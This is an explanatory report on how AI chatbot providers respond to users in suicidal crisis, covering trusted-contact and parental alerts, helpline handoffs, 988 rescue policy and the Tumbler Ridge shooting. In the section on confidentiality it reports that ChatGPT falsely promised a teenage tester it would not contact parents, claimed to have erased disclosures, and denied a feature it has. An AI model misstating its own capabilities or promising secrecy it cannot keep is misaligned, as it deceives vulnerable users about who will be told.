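> **Urgent: please check on Sam Lee now.** Sam chose you as a trusted contact. At 11:40 p.m. your time on Thursday 3 December, Sam talked to our chatbot about wanting to die by suicide. A trained member of our staff read the conversation and is concerned. We could be wrong, and we don't know how Sam is now. Call Sam. Say you heard from us, and ask, "Are you thinking about suicide?" If you think Sam is in immediate danger, call 911. If you aren't sure what to do, call or text 988. Sam knows we might contact you. We haven't told anyone else. Reply 1 if you are checking on Sam, or 2 if you can't.

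The heading includes a name and a task for the contact but leaves out the reason for the alert, so the reason doesn't appear on the lock screen. The reminder that Sam chose them helps the contact understand why a technology company is writing to them. The contact also doesn't need to give a password, make a payment or follow a link, so the alert looks less like a scam.

The contact learns more from "talked about wanting to die by suicide" than from "related to suicide," and the message still doesn't quote Sam. The provider should use the phrase only when it is true and reword it when the concern is different. Mentioning a staff member shows that a person has checked the software's assessment. The provider admits it could be wrong so that the contact asks Sam instead of assuming the worst.

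The contact needs to know that Sam knows an alert might be sent, so they don't have to invent a reason for calling. They also need to know that nobody else has been told, or they may assume Sam's family is already there. The suggested question helps a contact who has never asked it before and is afraid of getting it wrong.

The model leaves out OpenAI's assurance that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe. The assurance is true and kind, but in the first few seconds it could make the message seem less urgent. The provider could send it as soon as the contact replies, with fuller advice.

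### What the recipient should do

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives mostly sound advice. The contact should find a private moment, ask plainly about suicide and listen before trying to solve anything. OpenAI notes that research has found no evidence that asking puts the idea into someone's head, though many people fear it will. If the person says yes, the contact can ask whether they are thinking of acting today or soon, and what would help them feel safe. OpenAI also warns against making the person feel guilty, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt everyone.

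The suggested opening lines are less convincing. OpenAI says the contact can keep the conversation general at first, for example by saying that the person hasn't seemed like themselves lately. But the user has already been warned that the contact may get an alert, and could find the pretence insulting. It would be kinder and more honest to say, "I got a message from ChatGPT and I wanted to hear your voice."

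OpenAI's page doesn't cover making the home safer, the last step of Stanley and Brown's safety plan. A friend or parent who can get to the house is well placed to help with this. The contact asks whether the person has thought about how they would kill themselves, then moves anything the person might use out of reach, preferably out of the house. Stanley and Brown advise having someone else remove the most dangerous items, because a suicidal person who removes them alone has to handle them. A crisis counsellor can talk the contact through this by phone.

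A parent can also stay close overnight and arrange an appointment. OpenAI tells parents to ask about immediate safety and listen without judgment. It would help to add that they should not demand to see the conversation or confiscate the phone as punishment, since the teenager would learn that confiding leads to trouble.

Sometimes the person will say they are fine. OpenAI suggests that the contact offer to bring in someone else, agree on a time to check in again, and respect a wish not to talk if the person seems able to stay safe. A contact who can't reach the person should try another channel, then somebody nearby, and call the emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate.

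### If the recipient doesn't respond

OpenAI sends alerts through several channels, but its pages describe no way for a trusted contact to confirm they have seen one. When it launched parental controls, OpenAI said it was working out when to call the emergency services if it detected an imminent threat and could not reach a parent. To apply such a rule, the company has to know whether it has reached the parent, which a delivered text message doesn't show.

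The reply in the model alert partly solves this. If nobody replies within about 15 minutes, the provider should phone, because a call can wake someone. If the contact still doesn't answer or replies that they can't help, the provider should try a second contact, if the user has named one. It should also tell the user, who may be counting on a visit: "We haven't been able to reach your contact. Can we connect you to a counsellor now?"

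A contact who doesn't answer a text at 3 a.m. is usually asleep. Their silence isn't evidence that the user is in more danger, so it shouldn't be enough reason to send the police.

### Consent given in advance

The autonomy argument for Trusted Contact is that the user makes every important choice, including whether to have a contact and who it is, while they can think clearly. If they later become convinced that nobody wants to hear from them, sending the alert carries out a decision they made when they didn't believe that. On this view, sending it respects the user more than staying silent would.

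The objection is that people are allowed to change their minds. A woman who enrolled in May may have good reasons in November for not wanting her sister to know, and having been calmer in May doesn't prove that her earlier decision was better. Suicidal thoughts don't by themselves show that someone has lost the capacity to decide whom to tell. She also couldn't have known in May what the crisis would be about, and if it is about her sister, she never really consented to this alert.

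Psychiatry has dealt with this problem through advance directives, legal documents in which people state, while well, what treatment they would accept in a future mental health crisis, and often who should speak for them. A directive normally takes effect only when a clinician finds that the person can no longer make treatment decisions. That finding justifies following the earlier wishes over the present ones. Washington State lets people choose, when they sign, whether they can revoke the directive while they lack capacity.

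Trusted Contact has no such finding, since a reviewer reading a chat can't assess capacity. But it also does much less to the person. A directive can lead to medication or a hospital stay that the patient is refusing at the time, while an alert leads to a phone call the user can decline to answer. The weaker safeguard is therefore defensible, as long as the user can still say no. OpenAI should make clear that removing the contact also stops an alert under review.

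Some users would prefer to be held to their earlier decision. OpenAI could let them choose at enrolment, as Washington does, to have any removal of the contact take effect only after a delay of, say, 24 hours. The form could also be as detailed as a good directive, so that users can record things a single tick box can't, such as that they want a call before a visit or that their father must not find out. A few days after an alert, the provider could ask whether the user was glad of it, since a "no" would be better evidence of their wishes than the original form.

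### Conditional confidentiality for teenagers

A teenager's consent counts for less in law than an adult's, and a parent has responsibilities that a friend doesn't. Doctors who treat adolescents have settled on a compromise called conditional confidentiality. The doctor keeps what the teenager says private, even from parents, unless there is a serious risk of harm to the teenager or someone else, or the law requires a report, for example of abuse. The doctor explains these limits before the teenager says anything sensitive. A doctor who has to tell a parent normally tells the teenager first and discusses with them how to do it.

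In the United States, the Society for Adolescent Medicine argued in its 2004 position paper, *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents*, that confidential care is well grounded in ethics, clinical practice and research, and noted that federal and state laws protect it. In practice, though, young patients tend to be unsure which topics a doctor may disclose to their parents, according to *A Matter of Trust*, a 2024 review of confidentiality in the mental health care of minors. The review cites research in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

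ChatGPT's parental alerts follow the first part of the rule, because OpenAI keeps the conversation private and alerts the parent only about a serious concern. They don't clearly follow the rest. A doctor explains the rule at the first appointment, but a teenager might have linked accounts a year before the conversation that triggers an alert. ChatGPT could briefly repeat the rule when a teenager first raises a sensitive subject, and warn the teenager before sending an alert, as it does with adults.

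### Whether the prospect of an alert stops people confiding

The best experiment on this is almost 30 years old. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with limits, or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

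| | No mention of confidentiality | Either promise |
|---|---|---|
| Would disclose sensitive information | 39% | 46.5% |
| Would seek care in future | 53% | 67% |

Of the students who heard a doctor promise complete confidentiality, 72% would return to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a doctor promise confidentiality but explain its limits. Explaining the limits therefore made students less willing to return. The 62% was still higher than the 53% for the doctor who said nothing about confidentiality, although chance could explain a gap of that size between groups of fewer than 200 students.

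*Confidentiality in health care* (Cheng and colleagues, 1993) reports a survey of 1,295 students at three schools in Massachusetts. 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and a quarter would forgo care in some situations to keep their parents from finding out. More students, 69%, had concerns they wanted to keep from friends and classmates, so alerting a friend isn't always less embarrassing for a teenager than alerting a parent.

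Compulsory notification provokes a stronger reaction. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (Reddy and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives, 59% of the girls said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Although the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives, 11% said they would stop or delay tests or treatment for infections. Similarly, a teenager who knows that ChatGPT alerts parents about suicide may stop asking it about sex or drugs.

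A larger study, *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services* (Jones, Purcell and colleagues, 2005), found a milder response. It surveyed 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. Most said they would continue to use the clinic or would turn to over-the-counter contraceptives, MDedge reported. This is compatible with the result from Reddy's team, which counted any service a girl would stop or delay. In the later study, a girl who switched to condoms still counted among the majority. A notification rule also matters less to the girls, about 60% of those surveyed, who said their parents already knew they went to the clinic.

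*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a nationally representative survey of people aged 12 to 21, found that a fifth had used chatbots for mental health advice. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody they had done so, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). An alert would therefore often reveal the chatbot use as well as the distress. It would also remove much of the reason for using a chatbot, since Varadarajan and colleagues concluded that people mostly turned to AI to avoid the downsides of telling others, not because they couldn't get care.

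Some people do confide when they know humans may step in. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) followed adults who used a mental health chatbot with clinical staff behind it. Of 650 users with symptoms, 133 screened positive for suicide risk at the start. Within 30 days, another 39 users had triggered a risk alert through what they wrote to the chatbot or reported on a depression questionnaire, bringing the total to 172. But the study had no comparison group without escalation, and people who object to being monitored are unlikely to join such a study.

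The clinic studies probably get the direction of the effect right for chatbots, but they can't be used to estimate its size. They measured what teenagers said they would do, not what they did. Reddy asked girls how they would respond if their parents were notified about an ordinary prescription, whereas a chatbot alert follows only a serious concern. There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. *The Goldilocks Zone*, a 2025 paper on suicide-related queries to AI, cites strong evidence that some people disclose more about their mental health when they aren't face to face with anyone, and an alert removes part of that protection. It is also much easier for a teenager to switch chatbots than to find another doctor.

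The 10-point drop in willingness to return in the 1997 experiment amounts to about 14% of the students who would have returned after a promise of complete confidentiality. For a rough calculation, suppose alerts deterred the same proportion of suicidal teenagers from confiding in a chatbot. Of 100 who would have confided in secret, 86 still would. The software and reviewers assumed in the earlier worked example together catch 72% of crises, so about 62 parents would get an alert. Alerts would then do more good than harm unless losing one teenager's confidence was more than four times as bad as alerting one parent was good. But if the system caught only one crisis in ten, about nine parents would get an alert, and 14 teenagers would still have been deterred from confiding. Alerts could therefore do more harm than good if detection is poor, because the prospect of an alert deters teenagers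 whether or not the system works.

### When ChatGPT promises not to tell

On 17 September 2026, ChatGPT told a tester for the Youth AI Safety Institute, who was using a 16-year-old's account linked to a parent's, that it was nonjudgmental and wouldn't contact the parents, although alerts exist for such accounts. In another test, a tester using a 13-year-old's account described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but also recommended talking to an adult.

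The institute published a single example of the false promise, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how common it is. The promise may be true in a narrow sense, because OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert and ChatGPT itself contacts no one, but a 16-year-old would not understand it that way. The most likely explanation is that the model had no reliable information about the alerts. ChatGPT similarly told an NPR producer that it had no trusted contact feature.

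Falsely promising confidentiality does more damage than saying nothing about alerts. A teenager who hears nothing about them may still wonder, check the settings or hold something back. The promise removes the reason to do any of that, and the teenager then confides in the mistaken belief that nobody else will be told. The promise is also likely to encourage teenagers to confide, since the students in the 1997 experiment were most willing to return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality.

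If an alert goes out, the teenager discovers the lie at a very bad time, when a worried parent comes through the door. They may blame the parent for spying and decide never to confide in anyone again. Adolescents give confidentiality more weight than adults do when judging whether to trust a doctor, according to *Earning trust and losing it*, an article for family doctors. The lie could be dangerous for a teenager who is afraid of a parent. If no alert goes out, a teenager who half hoped that someone would notice has still been told that nobody will.

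OpenAI could fix this by giving the model the relevant facts about the account. ChatGPT could then answer: "I can't promise that. Your account is linked to a parent's, and if OpenAI's staff think you're in serious danger, they may tell your parent. They won't share what you wrote." Some teenagers would stop confiding in it at that point, but ChatGPT could still give them a helpline number and ask whether there is another adult they would rather tell.

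## Passing the user to a crisis counsellor

A crisis counsellor can help users who have no trusted contact, or who don't want a friend or parent to know. Unlike most friends, counsellors are also trained to judge how much danger someone is in. Most chatbots still leave it to the user to contact a counsellor.

### From a phone number to a live counsellor

In the simplest crisis referral, the chatbot gives a phone number, and the user has to leave the app and dial it. A one-tap button starts the call, text or web chat, but the user still has to explain everything to a stranger from the beginning. In a warm handoff, the conversation stays open until a counsellor joins, and the counsellor receives whatever the user has agreed to share.

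ChatGPT offers local helplines that users can message with one click, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. The helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that says its directory lists more than 1,500 crisis services in over 170 countries. ThroughLine chooses which ones to show based on the user's location.

Anthropic also uses ThroughLine's directory. When separate software detects signs of distress, Claude shows a banner with helplines and a link to a safety plan from Koko, a non-profit that makes free mental health tools. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the plan takes about five minutes, far less than one made with a clinician. The banner then doesn't reappear for about two hours. This avoids nagging users, but someone who dismisses it at 11 p.m. could be in much greater danger by midnight. Claude can still suggest a helpline in its replies.

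Gemini keeps its crisis options on screen for the rest of the conversation. Jones Bell and Richardson wrote that users can chat, call, text or open the hotline's website with one touch. The chat option leads to a human crisis agent, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*, but that person works for the hotline and doesn't join the Gemini conversation.

Meta AI directs teenagers to helplines as well as to trusted adults. Meta had more than 75 clinicians review the assistant's responses, and is using their feedback to stop it from ending these conversations too abruptly. Character.AI, the companion app, told CrisisTalk that it worked with ThroughLine and Koko, but its reporter needed several clicks to reach the resources. The reporter also found that ChatGPT gave mental health resources in text but not in voice mode. Both tests took place when ChatGPT ran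 on an older model, GPT-4o.

By early December 2026, none of these services appeared to bring a live counsellor into the conversation. Heidecke told Platformer in 2025 that OpenAI was exploring something similar, connecting users with mental health experts. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) lists handoffs among the field's open problems, especially for users who prefer talking to AI.

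### How often ChatGPT gives a referral

The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The comparison covered 201 prompts that the institute's psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource.

| ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
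| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The change in hotline mentions varied widely by topic. They fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, they fell from 88% to 77%, while the share of replies with any resource stayed at 88%, so about one in eight offered none.

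The launch may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. The institute also didn't measure how consistently its testers scored the replies.

More advice to involve a trusted adult could make up for some of the missing hotlines. A teenager with a caring parent may get more help from that parent than from a stranger on the phone. But one of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and someone in that position also needs a hotline. The share of replies that told the teenager to act immediately, for example by going to an emergency room, also fell from 88% to 78%.

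ChatGPT's unnecessary referrals on ADHD prompts may be less serious than they sound, because the institute counts a doctor as a resource and some of those replies may only have suggested seeing one.

### Whether users follow a referral

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant grew frustrated with the repeated referrals and went to sleep.

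However, 60% did something else that clinicians would encourage. They used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend, relative or other peer (18%). One participant calmed down enough to call their regular therapist in the morning.

The survey covered only 53 people, recruited through a mental health charity, and each described only their most memorable crisis. If 5% of people like them did call a helpline, a survey of that size could include none of them. Among the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week in OpenAI's estimate, 5% would be 60,000 people, so referrals are worth keeping even if most users ignore them.

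Ajmani and colleagues recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user work out whom to contact and what to say before it suggests making contact. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) likewise argues that a chatbot that refuses to engage with someone in crisis misses a chance to help. Both papers have several authors who work for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot, but the survey responses support their point.

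A live handoff would suit some users much better than others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.8% of participants ranked an immediate human connection first among the possible replies, and 24.8% ranked it last. A provider should therefore offer the connection and continue the conversation if the user declines. Many users may prefer someone they already know, since 71.3% of the participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

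### One handoff, step by step

Suppose Ana, who is 26 and lives in Tucson, tells a chatbot at 1 a.m. that she wants to die. She is more comfortable in Spanish than in English. A good warm handoff could go like this:

1. **Check for an emergency.** The chatbot asks whether Ana has already hurt herself or is about to. If so, she needs emergency services, not a place in a queue.
2. **Ask for consent.** The chatbot offers a human counsellor and tells Ana how long the wait is. It explains that the counsellor will keep the conversation private unless her life seems to be in immediate danger, and may then send help even if she refuses it.
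3. **Find the right service.** The chatbot asks which city she is in and which language she prefers. 988 Lifeline offers text and chat in Spanish. If the only Spanish-speaking counsellor free is in another state, Ana can choose between sharing a language and getting someone who knows local services.
4. **Agree on a summary.** The chatbot drafts a few sentences: "Ana has been thinking about suicide since she lost her job last week. She says she hasn't hurt herself tonight. She doesn't want her sister to know." Ana deletes the part about her job and approves the rest.
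5. **Wait together.** The chatbot keeps talking with Ana and updates the waiting time. After ten minutes it offers another helpline or a call to her trusted contact.
6. **Introduce the counsellor.** The counsellor joins and gives a name, and the chatbot stops replying. Ana can see that she is now talking to a person.
7. **Recover from a dropped connection.** If the chat disconnects, the counsellor reopens it or calls the number Ana agreed to share. If neither works, the chatbot tells her how to get back to the same counsellor.
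8. **Close the handoff.** Ana and the counsellor agree on what she will do next. The provider learns that the connection worked, but not what they discussed.

Varadarajan and colleagues suggest a similar summary to help users prepare for a conversation with a clinician or trusted person. A summary is quicker to read than a transcript and reveals less. But the chatbot may omit something important or get it wrong, so the counsellor should still ask about suicide directly. Ana should also be able to send nothing and remain anonymous.

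Current referrals offer the least help while the user waits for a counsellor. OpenAI advises users who find a line busy to keep trying or switch to text or chat. Anthropic also suggests trying another helpline or filling in the safety plan while they wait. The advice is sensible, but someone who has just found the courage to call may not try twice. Providers should turn off anything that could interrupt the conversation. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers to rate the app.

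### Finding enough counsellors

If one in ten of the roughly 170,000 people a day in OpenAI's estimate accepted a handoff, counsellors would have 17,000 more conversations a day. At 40 minutes each, these would take more than 11,000 hours a day.

Jones Bell and Richardson announced that Google is giving crisis helplines $30 million over three years. If an hour of counselling cost $40, that would pay for fewer than 700 hours a day over that period. Google doesn't present the money as payment for handoffs, but the estimate shows how demand could far exceed supply. A provider that sends many people to a helpline should pay for the extra staff, because otherwise its users will mostly make everyone else wait longer.

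AI could also help counsellors take more conversations. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) studied a large deployment of software that drafts counsellors' messages. Almost all the counsellors accepted the software, but the researchers warn that editing drafts may make them less engaged. The researchers suggest letting clients who are comfortable with AI start with an automated counsellor, with a human available if needed, and sending everyone else straight to a person. They didn't test how well AI counselling works by itself. Someone who has just left a chatbot to talk to a human would presumably want to know if software was drafting the replies.

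### When 988 sends emergency services

Most handoffs in the United States would probably go to the 988 Lifeline. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about suicide and to carry out a fuller safety assessment if the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. If the person is at imminent risk or has begun an attempt, the counsellor must look for the least invasive way to keep them safe.

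988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) describes an approach that favours collaboration over coercion. The counsellor works from what the person wants and is able to do, and considers every alternative, such as a visit from a friend or a mobile crisis team, before requesting emergency services.

If the person can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or an attempt is in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services even without consent. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review each request afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. The crisis centre must also check that responders reached the person. Chatbot providers could likewise review their own alerts and check that help arrived. The policy was due for review in May 2026, so some details may have changed.

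Active rescue is rare among 988 callers as a whole. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) analysed nearly two million calls to centres that reported on imminent risk between late 2019 and 2023. Emergency services were dispatched for 2.0% of these calls. Counsellors recorded 16,779 dispatches as voluntary and 16,402 as involuntary. In the remaining dispatches, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether the person had consented. At least 0.8% of all calls therefore led to a dispatch without consent.

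The rate was much higher among callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Emergency services went out on 59% of those calls, and on at least a quarter of them without the caller's consent. People who arrive through a chatbot's crisis handoff are probably at higher risk than the average caller, so reassuring them with the 2% figure would be misleading.

Practice also differs between centres. In a 2007 sample from four centres, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some centres may have had callers at greater risk, but whether a call leads to a dispatch probably also depends on who answers.

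In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults cited by Drapeau, 41% were concerned that the 988 crisis line would send law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. CBS News reported about one in five for the same survey, possibly because it counted only the strongest answers.

A trusted contact who calls 988 for advice can also set off an active rescue. In a 2022 study, Madelyn Gould, who studies crisis lines at Columbia University, and her colleagues examined 172 calls about another person at imminent risk. Emergency services became involved in 58% of them. The caller contacted emergency services in about a third of all calls, and the counsellor did so in about a quarter.

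### Trans Lifeline's refusal

Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people, doesn't call emergency services unless the caller asks. Its *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* argues that a 911 call almost always brings police, that most American police departments don't require training in mental health crises, and that officers may use force, sometimes deadly force. Its *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions and more investment in crisis care based on consent.

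Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* describes active rescue as very common on American suicide hotlines. This is wrong for 988 callers as a whole, but fair for those at imminent risk, who have the most reason to care about the policy. Critics also doubt that 988 has changed much since it dropped the term "active rescue" in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

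988 Lifeline (2024) defends its policy by saying that its main mission is to prevent suicide among its users. The service also has a history of doing too little. Researchers who listened in on calls to an earlier American hotline network in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went to only six, and in ten cases the counsellor did nothing to start a rescue. Those findings led to stricter guidelines.

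The best argument for letting 988 send emergency services without a caller's consent is that someone who loses consciousness during a call can't change their mind and ask for an ambulance. Trans Lifeline doesn't send them without consent, and the best argument for its policy is that some people will talk only if they know nobody will send the police. I don't know of any study that compares deaths under the two policies. A chatbot could at least let adults choose by showing next to each helpline whether it sends emergency services without consent.

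### What callers say afterwards

Gould and colleagues also studied whether calls help, and in 2007 reported on 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them again in the following weeks and found that hopelessness and pain had fallen further. Of these 380, about 12% said the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves, and about 3% had attempted suicide since.

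In a study that Gould's team published in 2025, 88% of 437 suicidal callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. Differences in how the researchers asked the question probably explain much of the gap between 12% and 88%.

In 2016 the team also published a study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk. In 39% of them, the counsellor judged that the danger had fallen enough to make active rescue unnecessary. This supports trying to calm the situation first, though the counsellors were assessing their own calls.

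None of these studies had a control group, since researchers can't ethically leave suicidal callers unanswered. People tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have felt better a few hours later anyway. In the 2007 study, researchers couldn't follow up with about two-thirds of the callers, who may have done worse than the rest. The studies are good evidence that callers find the conversation a relief, but weaker evidence that it prevents deaths. Controlled trials of other kinds of contact provide some of the missing evidence. Callers had also decided to call on their own, so people who accept a chatbot's offer to connect them may benefit less.

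### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Sending a summary to a counsellor creates a new record of the user's crisis, which the receiving service may use for other purposes. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, set up Loris in 2018 to sell customer service software. It held a stake in the company and gave it anonymised data from crisis conversations to help develop the product. Alexandra Levine reported the arrangement in Politico in January 2022.

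Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. Critics answered that someone in a suicidal crisis doesn't read pages of terms, and that people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. Within days of the report, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data with Loris and asked the company to delete what it had received.

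The critics were right that Ana can agree to send a counsellor three sentences without agreeing to let anyone use them to improve a commercial product. The provider and helpline should sign a contract that limits use of the summary to her care, sets a date for deleting it and bars both from training AI on it. The same limits should cover anything the helpline sends back. OpenAI and Anthropic currently avoid the problem by sharing no conversations with helplines, but their users have to explain their situation again to the counsellor.

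### What California and New York require

California's SB 243 bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol that covers preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Companies must publish the protocol online. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The reports must not include personal information about users. The state's public health department, CDPH, will review the data and use it to make further policy recommendations.

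The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because detection has improved, or because the chatbot has started giving hotline numbers to people asking about ADHD. It would be more useful to know how many users tapped the button and how many reached a person. Helplines could supply the second number as a total, without identifying anyone.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California, New York doesn't require companies to file an annual report.

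As enacted, neither law requires a warm handoff or limits how long users may wait for a counsellor. A company can meet the referral requirement in both states by showing a phone number.

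## Calling the police or emergency services

A 988 counsellor may send emergency services to a caller who refuses help. A chatbot provider can also contact emergency services directly, but usually it doesn't know the user's exact address and no one on its staff has spoken to the user. Providers follow different rules for users who may kill themselves and users who may attack someone else.

There is good reason to treat a planned attack differently from suicidal thoughts. The target of an attack doesn't know about the conversation and can't take precautions, so the user's privacy is a weak reason for silence. Police are also equipped to stop an attack. Suicidal thoughts are not a crime, and someone who has them usually needs company, treatment or an ambulance more than an armed officer. However, some people are a danger to both themselves and others, including the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who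 killed eight people and then herself.

### Current rules

OpenAI notifies police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). For users at risk of self-harm, the post describes local crisis resources, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature, which was then about to launch. The post doesn't mention calling the police about these users.

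In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. That autumn, Gizmodo wrote that ChatGPT steered suicidal users towards help, while human reviewers could report users who posed an imminent threat to others.

In September 2025, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. OpenAI's April 2026 post mentions only alerts to parents, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has ever called the police about a suicidal teenager.

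For adults, the main change since 2025 is Trusted Contact. Under the published rules, if an adult who has not enrolled tells ChatGPT that a suicide attempt is under way, ChatGPT will still only encourage them to call for help. OpenAI has a reasonable argument against a broad rule for calling the police. Sending police to just 1% of the roughly 170,000 people a day in its own estimate would mean 1,700 visits a day, many to the wrong place. But I think OpenAI should adopt an exception for attempts in progress, because it would cover far fewer people and those people may soon be unable to call anyone.

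Meta contacts emergency services about suicidal users of its social networks, and its standards also provide for contacting police about a genuine risk of physical harm to others. Google's policy on government requests allows it to give data to an agency if this could prevent a death or serious injury, in cases such as suicide prevention and school shootings. Anthropic's Transparency Hub mentions a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published a threshold for reporting a Gemini or Claude user on its own initiative.

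Police can also ask the provider for data. If a trusted contact receives an alert, can't find the user and calls 911, officers can ask OpenAI for data that might help locate the user. Under a policy that took effect in January (OpenAI, 2026), they must describe the emergency, name the records they want, and explain why the data are necessary and why there is no time to get a court order or warrant. OpenAI normally notifies users before giving their data to a government, but it can withhold the notice in an emergency.

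Such requests are rare. OpenAI received ten between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It doesn't explain the other nine, which may have been invalid or about accounts it could not find. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. About a dozen employees discussed what she had written, The Decoder reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

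On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

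Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar was publicly named. The company already had a system for catching banned users who return. O'Leary promised to strengthen it and to establish a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

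O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find an imminent risk. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

OpenAI seems to have made at least part of this change before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". However, she didn't mention any review of accounts already closed under the old criteria. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to those accounts as soon as it adopted them, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before the shooting. A provider that loosens its threshold should reopen the serious cases it recently decided not to refer.

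The second account also shows the weakness of banning someone without telling anyone. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor that account, but the user could carry on elsewhere. Under a similar measure OpenAI has since added, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). This may stop the chatbot from feeding the fixation, but each time it ends a chat, a person should also consider whether someone is in danger.

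Altman apologised to the community in April for not alerting the police. Victims and families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco that month, and 30 more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The province wants damages for costs such as a replacement school. It also wants a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

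The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) writes in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI denies specific executives took part in the decision.

### Whether a referral would have prevented the deaths

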